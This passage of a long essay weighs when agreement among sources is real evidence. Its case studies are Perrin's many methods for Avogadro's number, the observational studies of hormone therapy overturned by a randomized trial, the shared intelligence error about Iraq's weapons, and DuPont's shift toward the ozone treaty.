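|---|---|---|
| Height of grains in a liquid | 7.05 | Size and density of the grains |
| Displacement of grains | 7.15 | Size of the grains, viscosity, nearby walls |
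| Rotation of grains | 6.5 | Rough readings of angles |
| Water droplets formed on ions | 6 to 9 | Evaporation, several ions in one droplet |
| Helium produced by radium | 7.1 | Count of particles, volume of gas |
| Infrared radiation | 6 to 8 | Uncertain radiation constants |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 | Dust, crude measurements of light |

The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³, so Perrin's preferred figure of 7.05 × 10²³ was about 17 percent too high. Some of the agreement was also loose, since the blue sky gave a range of 3 to 15 × 10²³, which was compatible with many values of N. But nobody had known in advance that the methods would agree even roughly, and Perrin thought his first experiment could in principle have produced any figure from zero to infinity.

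### Errors that would have shown

The two methods that used grains were not fully independent, since both required the grains' radius. If Perrin had measured the radius as 5 percent too small, the height method would have given a value of N about 17 percent too high, because the grains' effective weight depends on the cube of the radius. The displacement method depends on the radius itself, so its value would have been only about 5 percent too high. The same mistake would therefore have made the two results disagree, and a careful experimenter might have noticed.

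Other errors affected only one of the two methods. Perrin's collaborator René Costantin later found that a nearby wall slows a grain down. This had inflated the displacement value, which fell from 6.9 to 6.4 × 10²³ when the team worked farther from the walls. The height method was unaffected because it depends on where the grains end up, not how fast they get there. The close match between the two methods in 1909 was therefore partly luck.

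Several rows of the table relied on Stokes's law, which relates a sphere's size to the speed at which it falls through a fluid. The law was used in Einstein's formula and in the measurements of charged droplets and dust, and it gave Perrin one way to find his grains' radius. Critics doubted that it held for such small objects, so Perrin tested it, as the editors of the Einstein Papers recount. He could also measure the grains without it, by dividing the length of the rows they formed as a drop of liquid dried by the number of grains in each row.

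The helium calculation did not need Stokes's law at all. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had counted the particles that a gram of radium gives off, about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ a second. Each particle becomes a helium atom, and in a sample that has stood long enough, radium and its products together give off four times as many. James Dewar had measured the helium produced in a day, which was 0.37 cubic millimeters. A day's particles therefore fill that volume, and a standard quantity of gas fills about 22.4 liters, so

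N = (4 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ × 86,400) × (22.4 × 10⁶ ÷ 0.37) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³

A mistake about the size of resin grains could not have affected this figure. A wish to agree with Perrin could not have affected the measurements either. Perrin noted that others had collected the data for different purposes, and that a colleague made the calculation only after Perrin had published his own results.

Some results did conflict, and each conflict led someone to look for an error. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed Brownian motion in Paris and concluded that Einstein's formula did not fit. Perrin at first suspected the formula, but when he tested it with grains of known size, it gave the value of N he already had. A method from Einstein's doctoral dissertation, based on how dissolved sugar thickens water, gave a value of N that did not match the one from radiation. Einstein drew Perrin's attention to the method in 1909,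 and Perrin's student Jacques Bancelin tried it. Einstein's student Ludwig Hopf then found a mistake in the original calculation, and the corrected value was 6.56 × 10²³, close to the others, according to the Einstein Papers.

### An opponent changes his mind

Wilhelm Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, had been among the most prominent opponents of atoms. According to the Einstein Papers, he belonged to a group who called themselves energeticists because they took energy to be the basic concept of physics. In the preface to a 1909 textbook, he announced that scientists now had experimental proof that matter is made of grains. In the passage, reproduced on the quotation site Lex Books, he credited J.J. Thomson's work on isolating and counting ions, and the agreement between Brownian motion and the theory of moving molecules, which he thought Perrin had established most conclusively.

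Ostwald had argued for years against the existence of atoms, so he had no obvious reason to welcome this evidence. Outsiders should give the most weight to this kind of endorsement, in which a member of a rival camp names the results that persuaded him. Two quite different lines of work were enough to convince him, far fewer than the thirteen methods usually associated with Perrin's case.

The new results did not persuade the physicist Ernst Mach at the time. Einstein later recalled that they had convinced both men, but the editors of the Einstein Papers found that Mach remained skeptical until at least 1910, when he was still calling the theory of moving molecules "hypothetical-fictive physics".

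### Did every method assume atoms?

*The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (van Fraassen, 2008) argues that philosophers misread this episode. The paper points out that counting resin grains measures Avogadro's number only if one already accepts a good deal of molecular theory, including the assumption that a visible grain behaves like a very large molecule. Perrin took for granted that matter consists of molecules. On van Fraassen's reading, Perrin's achievement was to tie the theory's quantities to measurements, so that physicists could test and use it. That made it a better scientific theory, but the measurements were not independent evidence that atoms exist.

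Coko replies that the methods depended on different further assumptions. The theory of radioactive decay has little to do with the theory of how grains settle in water. If those assumptions had been badly wrong, the numbers would have matched only by a remarkable coincidence. Physicists also made most of the measurements at about the same time without knowing one another's results, so they could not have adjusted their figures to fit.

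Van Fraassen accepts that the results could have disagreed, however tightly the theory was constructed, and this concession leaves Coko's argument mostly intact. Assuming that molecules exist doesn't settle how many there are, and if matter were continuous, there would be no reason for experiments on radium and resin to give the same count. A shared assumption weakens the evidence most when the results would agree even if the assumption were false, and this one doesn't seem to be of that kind.

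However, the agreement supports only part of the theory that Perrin used. He treated molecules as hard elastic balls, which they are not. Chen and Hricko argue in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality* that his work justified believing in discrete, countable particles but left much else in the theory unconfirmed. People can agree on a correct number while sharing a mistaken picture of the underlying reality.

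### Hormones and the heart

Heart disease is less common in women before menopause than in men of the same age, and estrogen improves cholesterol levels. Doctors therefore had a plausible reason to think that replacing the estrogen women lose at menopause would protect their hearts. From the 1970s on, researchers compared women who took hormones with women who did not, and most found less heart disease among the users.

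Stampfer and Colditz (1991) pooled these studies in *Estrogen replacement therapy and coronary heart disease*. The combined relative risk was 0.56, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.61, so estrogen users had about 44 percent less heart disease than nonusers. The studies they considered strongest gave a lower figure, 0.50. Stampfer and Colditz judged that differences between the two groups of women were unlikely to explain the result.

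Medical organizations acted on this evidence. In 1992 the American College of Physicians advised all postmenopausal women to consider preventive hormone therapy, and said that women with heart disease or a high risk of it were likely to benefit. This extended the therapy well beyond treating hot flashes, to healthy women who might take the drugs for decades.

In nearly all of the studies, however, women and their doctors had decided who took hormones. An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose that hormones have no effect on the heart. Half of all women are in good health and have a 2 percent risk of heart disease over some period, while the other half have a 6 percent risk. If three-quarters of hormone users come from the healthier half, but only one-quarter of nonusers do, then the risk among users is

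0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% = 3%

and the risk among nonusers is

0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 6% = 5%

The relative risk is 0.6, so a useless drug appears to prevent 40 percent of heart disease. Repeating the study in another city would give about the same result if healthier women there also preferred hormones. Pooling many such studies would narrow the confidence interval around 0.6 without moving it toward the true value of 1, because the interval reflects only chance error.

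Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as smoking, but not fully for those they have measured badly or not at all. There were early signs of a problem. In *Noncontraceptive estrogens and mortality* (1987), Petitti, Perlman and Sidney found that estrogen users were also less likely to die from accidents, homicide and suicide, which estrogen is unlikely to prevent. Matthews and colleagues followed women from before menopause and reported in 1996 that those who went on to take hormones already had lower blood pressure, better cholesterol levels and more education.

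Even taking pills regularly can be a sign of better health. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men with heart disease, 15 percent of the men who took most of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with 28 percent of those who took fewer. Women who stay on hormones for years are likely to look after their health in other ways too.

### The trial

In a randomized trial, participants don't choose their treatment. The Women's Health Initiative, a large research program funded by the US government, enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who had not had a hysterectomy. It randomly assigned 8,506 of them to a daily pill that combined estrogen with a progestin, a synthetic hormone that protects the lining of the womb, and 8,102 to a placebo. The investigators planned to follow the women for 8.5 years but stopped after an average of 5.2 years because the breast cancer results had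 crossed a preset safety limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

Their report, *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002), gave a hazard ratio of 1.29 for heart attacks and deaths from heart disease, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. A hazard ratio of 1.29 means the rate of these events was 29 percent higher among women on hormones than in the other group. The absolute difference was small, with 37 events a year per 10,000 women on hormones and 30 per 10,000 in the other group.

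The trial was stronger evidence against a large benefit than for harm. The investigators looked at the data repeatedly and at several outcomes, and adjusting for this widened the interval to between 0.85 and 1.97. That range includes 1, which means no effect, but excludes 0.56. An earlier trial, published in 1998, also found no overall benefit in women who already had heart disease.

Much of the older research had concerned estrogen without a progestin, so the 2002 result did not directly contradict all of it. A companion trial tested estrogen alone in 10,739 women with a prior hysterectomy. Its hazard ratio for heart disease, published in 2004, was 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.12, so estrogen alone did not come close to halving the risk either.

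### Age and time since menopause

The women in the 2002 trial were 63 years old on average, and many had gone through menopause more than a decade earlier. In the observational studies, women had typically started hormones around menopause. Some researchers proposed that estrogen slows the early stages of artery disease but can trigger clots once the disease is advanced. If so, both sets of results could be roughly right for the women studied.

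Rossouw, Prentice and colleagues tested the idea in 2007 by combining the two trials. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 0.76 (interval 0.50 to 1.16) for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.10 for those 10 to 19 years past it, and 1.28 (interval 1.03 to 1.58) for those 20 or more years past it. The trend favors the timing explanation, although the result for the first group is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a small harm.

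In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) examined the conflict by reanalyzing the Nurses' Health Study, one of the most influential sources of the original finding, as if its records came from a series of trials. At each two-yearly questionnaire, they identified women who would have been eligible for a trial and compared those who had just started hormones with those who had not. Earlier analyses had mostly compared current users with women who had never used hormones. Many current users had been taking the drugs for years, so those analyses could easily miss women who were harmed soon after starting.

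The new analysis gave a hazard ratio of 1.42 (confidence interval 0.92 to 2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole follow-up. The ratio was 0.84 for women within 10 years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. These figures were similar to the trial's. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the conflict between the two studies.

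This suggests that the usual explanation, that healthier women chose hormones, is incomplete. The nurses had still chosen their own treatment, yet most of the apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers changed the comparison. Healthier users probably explain some of the old result, and the way researchers defined users explains some too. In many separate studies, both problems made hormones look better for the heart than they were.

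Regulators have also moved away from applying the 2002 trial's findings to every woman. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove the prominent boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from menopause hormone products, while keeping one about cancer of the womb lining for estrogen taken alone. It advised that women who take hormones for symptoms throughout the body should generally start before 60 or within 10 years of menopause. Removing these warnings does not endorse the advice given in 1992, however. The drugs are approved to treat menopause symptoms and prevent bone loss, not to prevent heart disease, and in 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against using them to prevent chronic disease.

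### One mistake or many

The hormone studies would have passed several of the tests people apply to a consensus. Different teams in different places ran dozens of them, and a plausible biological account supported them. But they lacked what Miller calls varied lines of evidence, because nearly all of them compared women who had chosen hormones with women who had not. In the terms of the four-camp calculation, this shared research design was the common cause, and it produced agreement without any contact or pressure between the teams.

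A single mistake could therefore explain all the results, because the women who took hormones might have had less heart disease anyway. Petitti and her colleagues had evidence for this four years before the pooled estimate appeared. It is much harder to think of a mistake that would explain the agreement on Avogadro's number. Such a mistake would have to distort the settling of resin grains, the count of particles from radium and the volume of helium in a tube, each by just the amount needed to give the same wrong answer.

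## Iraq's weapons and the agreement of rival governments

Before the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, governments argued for months about whether to go to war, but their intelligence services disagreed much less about Iraq's weapons. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) found that apparently every service believed Saddam Hussein had active programs for weapons of mass destruction, even in countries that opposed the war. France and Germany had political reasons to challenge the American claims, so their agreement looked like strong evidence that the programs existed.

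The services were wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons soon after the Gulf War of that year. The group found no attempt to restart the nuclear weapons program after 1991, but it judged that Saddam had meant to resume chemical weapons work once international sanctions ended. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, compared these findings with the American agencies' earlier beliefs. According to its *Case Study*, about the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

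### Agreement on the weapons, not on the war

The intelligence services did differ over details. The British were less worried than the Americans about Iraq's nuclear capabilities but more convinced that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa (Jervis, 2017, *The mother of all post-mortems*). French President Jacques Chirac was a rare skeptic of the overall assessment. Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors, later recalled Chirac remarking that intelligence services "intoxicate each other".

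The governments disagreed far more about what to do. France and Germany opposed the invasion and wanted inspections to continue. Opponents of the war saw doubt about the weapons as a reason to let the inspectors finish, but according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2016), people inside the Bush administration saw it as a reason for war in itself. President Bush later said he would have gone ahead even if he had known Iraq had no such weapons, because Saddam wanted them and might one day get them. Anyone who cited the worldwide belief in Iraqi weapons as support for the invasion was therefore counting governments that held this belief but opposed the invasion.

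### The October estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, the agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons until senators asked for it in September 2002, during a debate about military action. The agencies finished it within weeks.

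*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. It estimated the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons but acknowledged having "little specific information" about it. It expressed high confidence in the chemical and biological judgments, and most US intelligence agencies had moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

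These judgments went well beyond earlier ones. In December 2000 the agencies had seen no major steps toward a nuclear program. Before an Iraqi source known as Curveball began talking that year, they had said only that Iraq could have biological weapons. The new claims depended mainly on aluminum tubes, Curveball's account, and satellite pictures of trucks.

The trucks were a distinctive kind of tanker that Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. When analysts saw them at ammunition depots in 2002, they inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons again. The number of shipments led them to infer that Iraqi forces already had the weapons, and therefore that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. If the trucks were carrying something else, all three conclusions failed. The agencies also had reports from human sources, but rated none highly reliable and only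 six moderately reliable.

The three weapons judgments were not independent either. Some chemical weapons analysts had doubted that Iraq had large stockpiles, but Curveball's reports of hidden biological laboratories helped to persuade them. Jervis thinks this reasoning can be sound, since a ruler who is building one forbidden weapon is more likely to be building others. But the agencies did not say they were reasoning this way, so a reader could easily take the chemical and biological findings as separate confirmations of Saddam's intentions.

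The intelligence services also remembered what inspectors had discovered after the 1991 war. Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than almost anyone had thought, and it had hidden much of the program. American analysts were determined not to underestimate Saddam again, and every other service that had followed these discoveries had some reason to draw the same lesson.

### One engineer and almost a hundred reports

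Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany. Starting in early 2000, he told German intelligence that Iraq was producing biological weapons in mobile laboratories, and that he had been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. The Germans questioned him and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which condensed them further and had sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies by September 2001.

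Three other people seemed to back him up.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What happened to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA withdrew it in 2004 as a fabrication |
| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He took it back in October 2003 |
| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a warning in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
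| A fourth source | 1 | The WMD Commission found it problematic, but the details are classified |

In the October estimate, the agencies attributed their judgment about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, who still included the exile group's man. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned other agencies about him but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. His information even appeared in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. A defense intelligence official who knew about the warning attended meetings to prepare the speech but didn't realize that the information came from the same man.

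Nobody on the American side had properly checked Curveball. The Germans refused the Americans direct access to him and said that he spoke no English. An American who met him once, in May 2000, noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The defense officials who distributed his reports saw themselves as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts found him credible largely because his account was detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already believed, and his reports then made them more confident in those beliefs.

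One warning came in 2001, when two foreign services noticed that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that the mobile laboratories were supposed to use. CIA analysts guessed that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002 another service that received Curveball's reports warned the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it thought much of his account was true.

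According to a CIA division chief, a German intelligence representative told him over lunch in the fall of 2002 that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The representative added that his service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. Officially, it continued to support Curveball's account. An internal CIA memo that December cited a 2001 meeting at which every participating service had judged Curveball's core reporting reliable. Several governments therefore appeared to confirm one man's account, even though the government that knew him best privately had doubts.

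After the invasion, Curveball's former supervisors told investigators that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq when the fatal accident supposedly happened. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency concluded that he had probably lied to get asylum, and found no evidence that the exile group had prompted him to lie.

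### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted them as bodies for 81-millimeter artillery rockets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also considered them poorly suited to centrifuges.

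The tubes could have worked in a centrifuge, but not well. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested them for the CIA and concluded that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from them to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. An Iraqi prototype from before the 1991 war had four to five times the capacity of a centrifuge made from these tubes. Iraq was also trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly developing a bomb had ever operated.

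However, the tubes Iraq was trying to buy exactly matched the ones in its rockets. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that its rockets used tubes of the same alloy, and the Energy Department published the matching dimensions in August 2001. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, advised that the tubes made poor rocket bodies, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. The center's two main rocket analysts later admitted that they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket on which it was based, the CIA refused because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

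Iraq's own explanation made no difference. The CIA called the rockets a "cover story", so evidence for rockets became evidence of Iraqi deception.

Most agencies sided with the CIA, but their votes were not equally informative. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyzes satellite imagery both supported the centrifuge theory when the agencies met to settle the estimate, though neither specialized in centrifuges or rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department and accepted its technical judgment, so the two dissents were not fully independent. The bureau also added its own reasons, including how little Iraq had done to keep the purchases secret.

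The agencies that agreed Iraq had a nuclear program disagreed about the evidence for it. The CIA and most others relied mainly on the tubes and gave little weight to reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its program, partly because of the African reports. An Energy Department analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say there was no program. Only the State Department's bureau rejected both kinds of evidence. It considered the uranium claims "highly dubious" and found no compelling case for a full nuclear program, though it thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them.

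A foreign service sent the CIA three reports about a reported uranium deal between Iraq and Niger, all based on forged documents. An Italian journalist gave copies of the documents to the US Embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. The IAEA recognized the forgeries as soon as it reviewed the documents. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush cited the British government for the claim that Saddam had sought African uranium. The British government still stands by that claim, based on evidence it has not shared with the United States.

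### Reasonable inference or political pressure

The WMD Commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments, as the Arms Control Association reported. The commission found it understandable, given Saddam's history, that the agencies suspected Iraq still had weapons. But it criticized them for treating that suspicion as a presumption, which led analysts to accept weak evidence for it and explain away evidence against it. They never seriously considered that Saddam might have ended his programs.

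In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler found that later checks had cast doubt on a high proportion of the human sources. It also worried that overreaction to past errors had let worst-case estimates lose their caveats and become the accepted view. Jervis notes that Britain had only five human sources, none of whom claimed firsthand knowledge of the programs. He also says that when one source described glass containers filled with poison gas, Britain's foreign intelligence service found the description credible, though it noticed a close resemblance to a weapon in the Hollywood film *The Rock*.

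Jervis's conclusion is more forgiving than most. He thinks the available evidence made Iraqi weapons programs the most plausible explanation of Saddam's behavior, but not a certain one. He says it was strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him in a criminal trial. The true explanation would have seemed absurd in 2002. Saddam apparently wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he had terrible weapons, and his scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces. Jervis thinks better analysis would have led to the same wrong conclusion, but with less confidence.

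He also doubts that political pressure caused the mistake. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war made the same mistake. American agencies resisted strong pressure to conclude that Saddam had a working alliance with al-Qaeda, and the State Department and the Air Force, two of the parts of government closest to policy, dissented on weapons. Pollack adds in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that the belief in aggressive Iraqi programs predated Bush's presidency.

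Foreign intelligence services made the same mistake, which is good evidence that pressure from the White House wasn't necessary for it. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the inference was reasonable, because they didn't reach it independently. They had followed the same inspections in the 1990s, and several had received reports from the same engineer. Jervis was not a complete outsider either, since he had chaired a CIA advisory panel and his study grew out of work he did for the government.

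Critics attribute more of the failure to politicians. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* notes that the campaign to sell the war began before the agencies wrote the estimate, and that Bush did not read the whole estimate at the time. Herring (2014) argues that the British government's public dossier presented Iraq's weapons with more certainty than the intelligence justified. The WMD Commission found no evidence that pressure had changed analysts' judgments, but said it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used those judgments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that readers therefore could not tell whether the White House had contributed to the problem by pushing too hard.

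The two accounts are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Pressure is a poor explanation for beliefs that formed years earlier, but it is a good explanation for why leaders presented those beliefs with such certainty and why the agencies failed to reconsider them as war approached. Jervis accepts much of this, and quotes a CIA official who answered doubts about Powell's speech by writing that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

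### What an outsider could have checked

An outsider in 2002 could not have discovered Curveball, since even some senior CIA officials did not know how much depended on him. The public version of the estimate usually stated as fact what the classified version had introduced with "we judge", and it left out the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programs. Mathews and Miller (2004), in *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates*, concluded from such differences that the intelligence agencies had themselves misrepresented their findings a week before Congress voted on the use of force.

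But an outsider could have noticed that the governments rarely gave a traceable source for their public claims. It was therefore safer to treat similar statements from Washington, London and Berlin as possible copies of a single report than as three confirmations. A legislator could have asked each government whether it had itself questioned the source.

The dispute over the tubes was easier to discover. Newspapers reported it, and the public estimate acknowledged that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, though it did not name the Energy Department. Dissent can strengthen a majority verdict, but these dissenters included the government's leading nuclear experts, whose objection should have counted for more than the votes of agencies that knew little about centrifuges.

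The best independent check came from the inspectors, who returned to Iraq in late 2002. They found nothing at a site supposedly central to the biological program, and they saw the aluminum tubes being used in rockets. Their search was incomplete. According to Butler, they had time to follow only about half of the leads Britain gave them. But finding nothing was still evidence against active programs. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer was initially 80 percent sure that Iraq had active programs, and that a round of inspections would miss real programs half the time. After one round that found nothing, the odds would fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67 percent. After a second round with the same result and the same chance of missing them, the odds would fall to 1:1, or 50 percent.

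One memo by CIA analysts argued that "years of fruitless searches" by earlier inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden its mobile laboratories. By that reasoning, no failed search could count as evidence that the laboratories did not exist. The Butler committee found it odd that British intelligence did not reassess its views as the new inspections continued, and Jervis found no reassessment by American intelligence either. In January 2003 the American agencies repeated their estimate that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent.

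## The ozone treaty and agreement by an industry with a stake

In September 1986 the American company DuPont called for worldwide limits on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, although it made more of them than anyone else. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. Environmental groups wanted to restrict them because they seemed to threaten the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

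Agreement against interest means endorsing a claim or measure that one stands to lose from. It can be unusually good evidence, because a company has little reason to back a costly restriction on its own product unless it thinks the restriction is needed. DuPont's support for the limits looked like such a case, but the company also knew how to make substitutes that would sell at much higher prices. An outsider had to find out whether the limits would cost DuPont anything before giving its support extra weight.

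### From a chemical theory to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory of what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. CFCs are so stable that nearly all the gas released by then was still in the air. They proposed that the gas slowly rises into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks it down and frees chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone to ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

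*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont responded by joining other chemical companies in paying for research, asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results, and warning that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. According to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, the company also promised in a June 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making any CFCs that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard. The promise left DuPont to decide which evidence was reputable. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman dismissing the theory as "a science fiction tale".

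Consumer companies moved faster than governments. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, others followed, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. European governments refused to do the same. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market and had so much spare capacity that the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade.

In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16 percent loss of ozone, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to control other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped found a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The academy then cut its forecast to 2 to 4 percent, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

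British scientists broke the stalemate in 1985 by reporting a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted such a rapid loss, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process caused it. CFC use was also growing again, in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, put this growth into atmospheric models and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

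The Alliance announced that September that it would support international limits, and DuPont then did the same. The two endorsements were not independent, because DuPont officials had worked within the Alliance to win its support. In its statement, DuPont said that current emissions posed no immediate hazard but that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. It estimated that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years, given the right incentives.

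In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. Aircraft measurements then linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists whose only member from industry was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Less than a week later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely, and it later committed to doing so by the turn of the century. In London in 1990, governments strengthened the treaty to end production by 2000.

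### Evidence or profit

DuPont's managers said that the evidence had persuaded them. Richard Heckert, the chairman in 1988, recalled that once hard evidence appeared, "we didn't hesitate to act". A colleague told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more emphasis on DuPont's commercial interests, along with the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that earned little. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill and capital to make them. By 1980 it had patented a process for making HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. But customers would not pay for substitutes while they could still buy CFCs, so the new market depended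 on governments restricting CFCs. The restrictions also had to be international, or European producers would gain at DuPont's expense, as they had after the aerosol ban. A DuPont manager later told MIT Sloan Management Review that companies in this industry "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

The two explanations fit different parts of the timeline.

| Date | What DuPont did | Evidence as the explanation | Profit as the explanation |
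|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Organized resistance to wider controls | Weak, since the forecast of ozone loss was high | Strong, since controls threatened its existing sales |
| Early 1980s | Stopped funding research on substitutes | Fair, since forecasts had fallen | Strong, since substitutes could not compete on price |
| September 1986 | Backed worldwide limits | Fair, since its own models showed that growth was dangerous | Strong, since limits would create a market for substitutes |
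| September 1987 | Supported a treaty with a 50 percent cut | Weak, since it still saw no need for cuts | Strong, since a domestic law might have been stricter |
| March 1988 | Announced a complete phase-out | Strong, since the panel had just reported | Fair, since profit explains the direction but not the date |

DuPont's support for the treaty in 1987 is especially hard to explain by evidence alone. The day after the treaty was signed, the Los Angeles Times reported that a company spokeswoman had said there was no need for it to impose cutbacks. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that DuPont preferred a compromise among many countries to an American law that might have required a faster phase-out.

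DuPont's accounts of its 1986 decision also varied. That December, Peter Montague's newsletter reported that a DuPont spokesman attributed the new position partly to a 40 percent drop in ozone over the South Pole each winter. But in its September statement, DuPont had not mentioned Antarctica and had cited measurements showing no lasting change in global ozone. European producers, who could read the same published science, suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted only a production cap that left room for growth.

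Profit does not fully explain DuPont's change of position either. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s but still fought controls in 1980. By 1986 the main commercial difference was that strict regulation looked likely, and the ozone hole had done much to make it so. New managers don't explain the change, since *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998) found that the management was consistent across the main changes in strategy. Loss of patent protection doesn't explain it either, because DuPont's patents on CFCs had expired in the 1940s.

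DuPont's decision of March 1988 is the best case for thinking that evidence changed the company's position. Before the treaty, DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, and it gave up that position within days of the panel's report. But the report affected DuPont's business prospects as well as its beliefs about the atmosphere, because managers expected it to make regulators move faster. One executive also argued that DuPont should announce first and get most of the credit. An outsider could not separate these motives from the timing of the decision alone.

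### What happened to the ozone layer

We can judge the ozone treaty by a long record of measurements. CFC use was growing before the treaty, and since about 2000 the concentration of ozone-depleting substances has been falling. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the concentration in the Antarctic stratosphere has dropped about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

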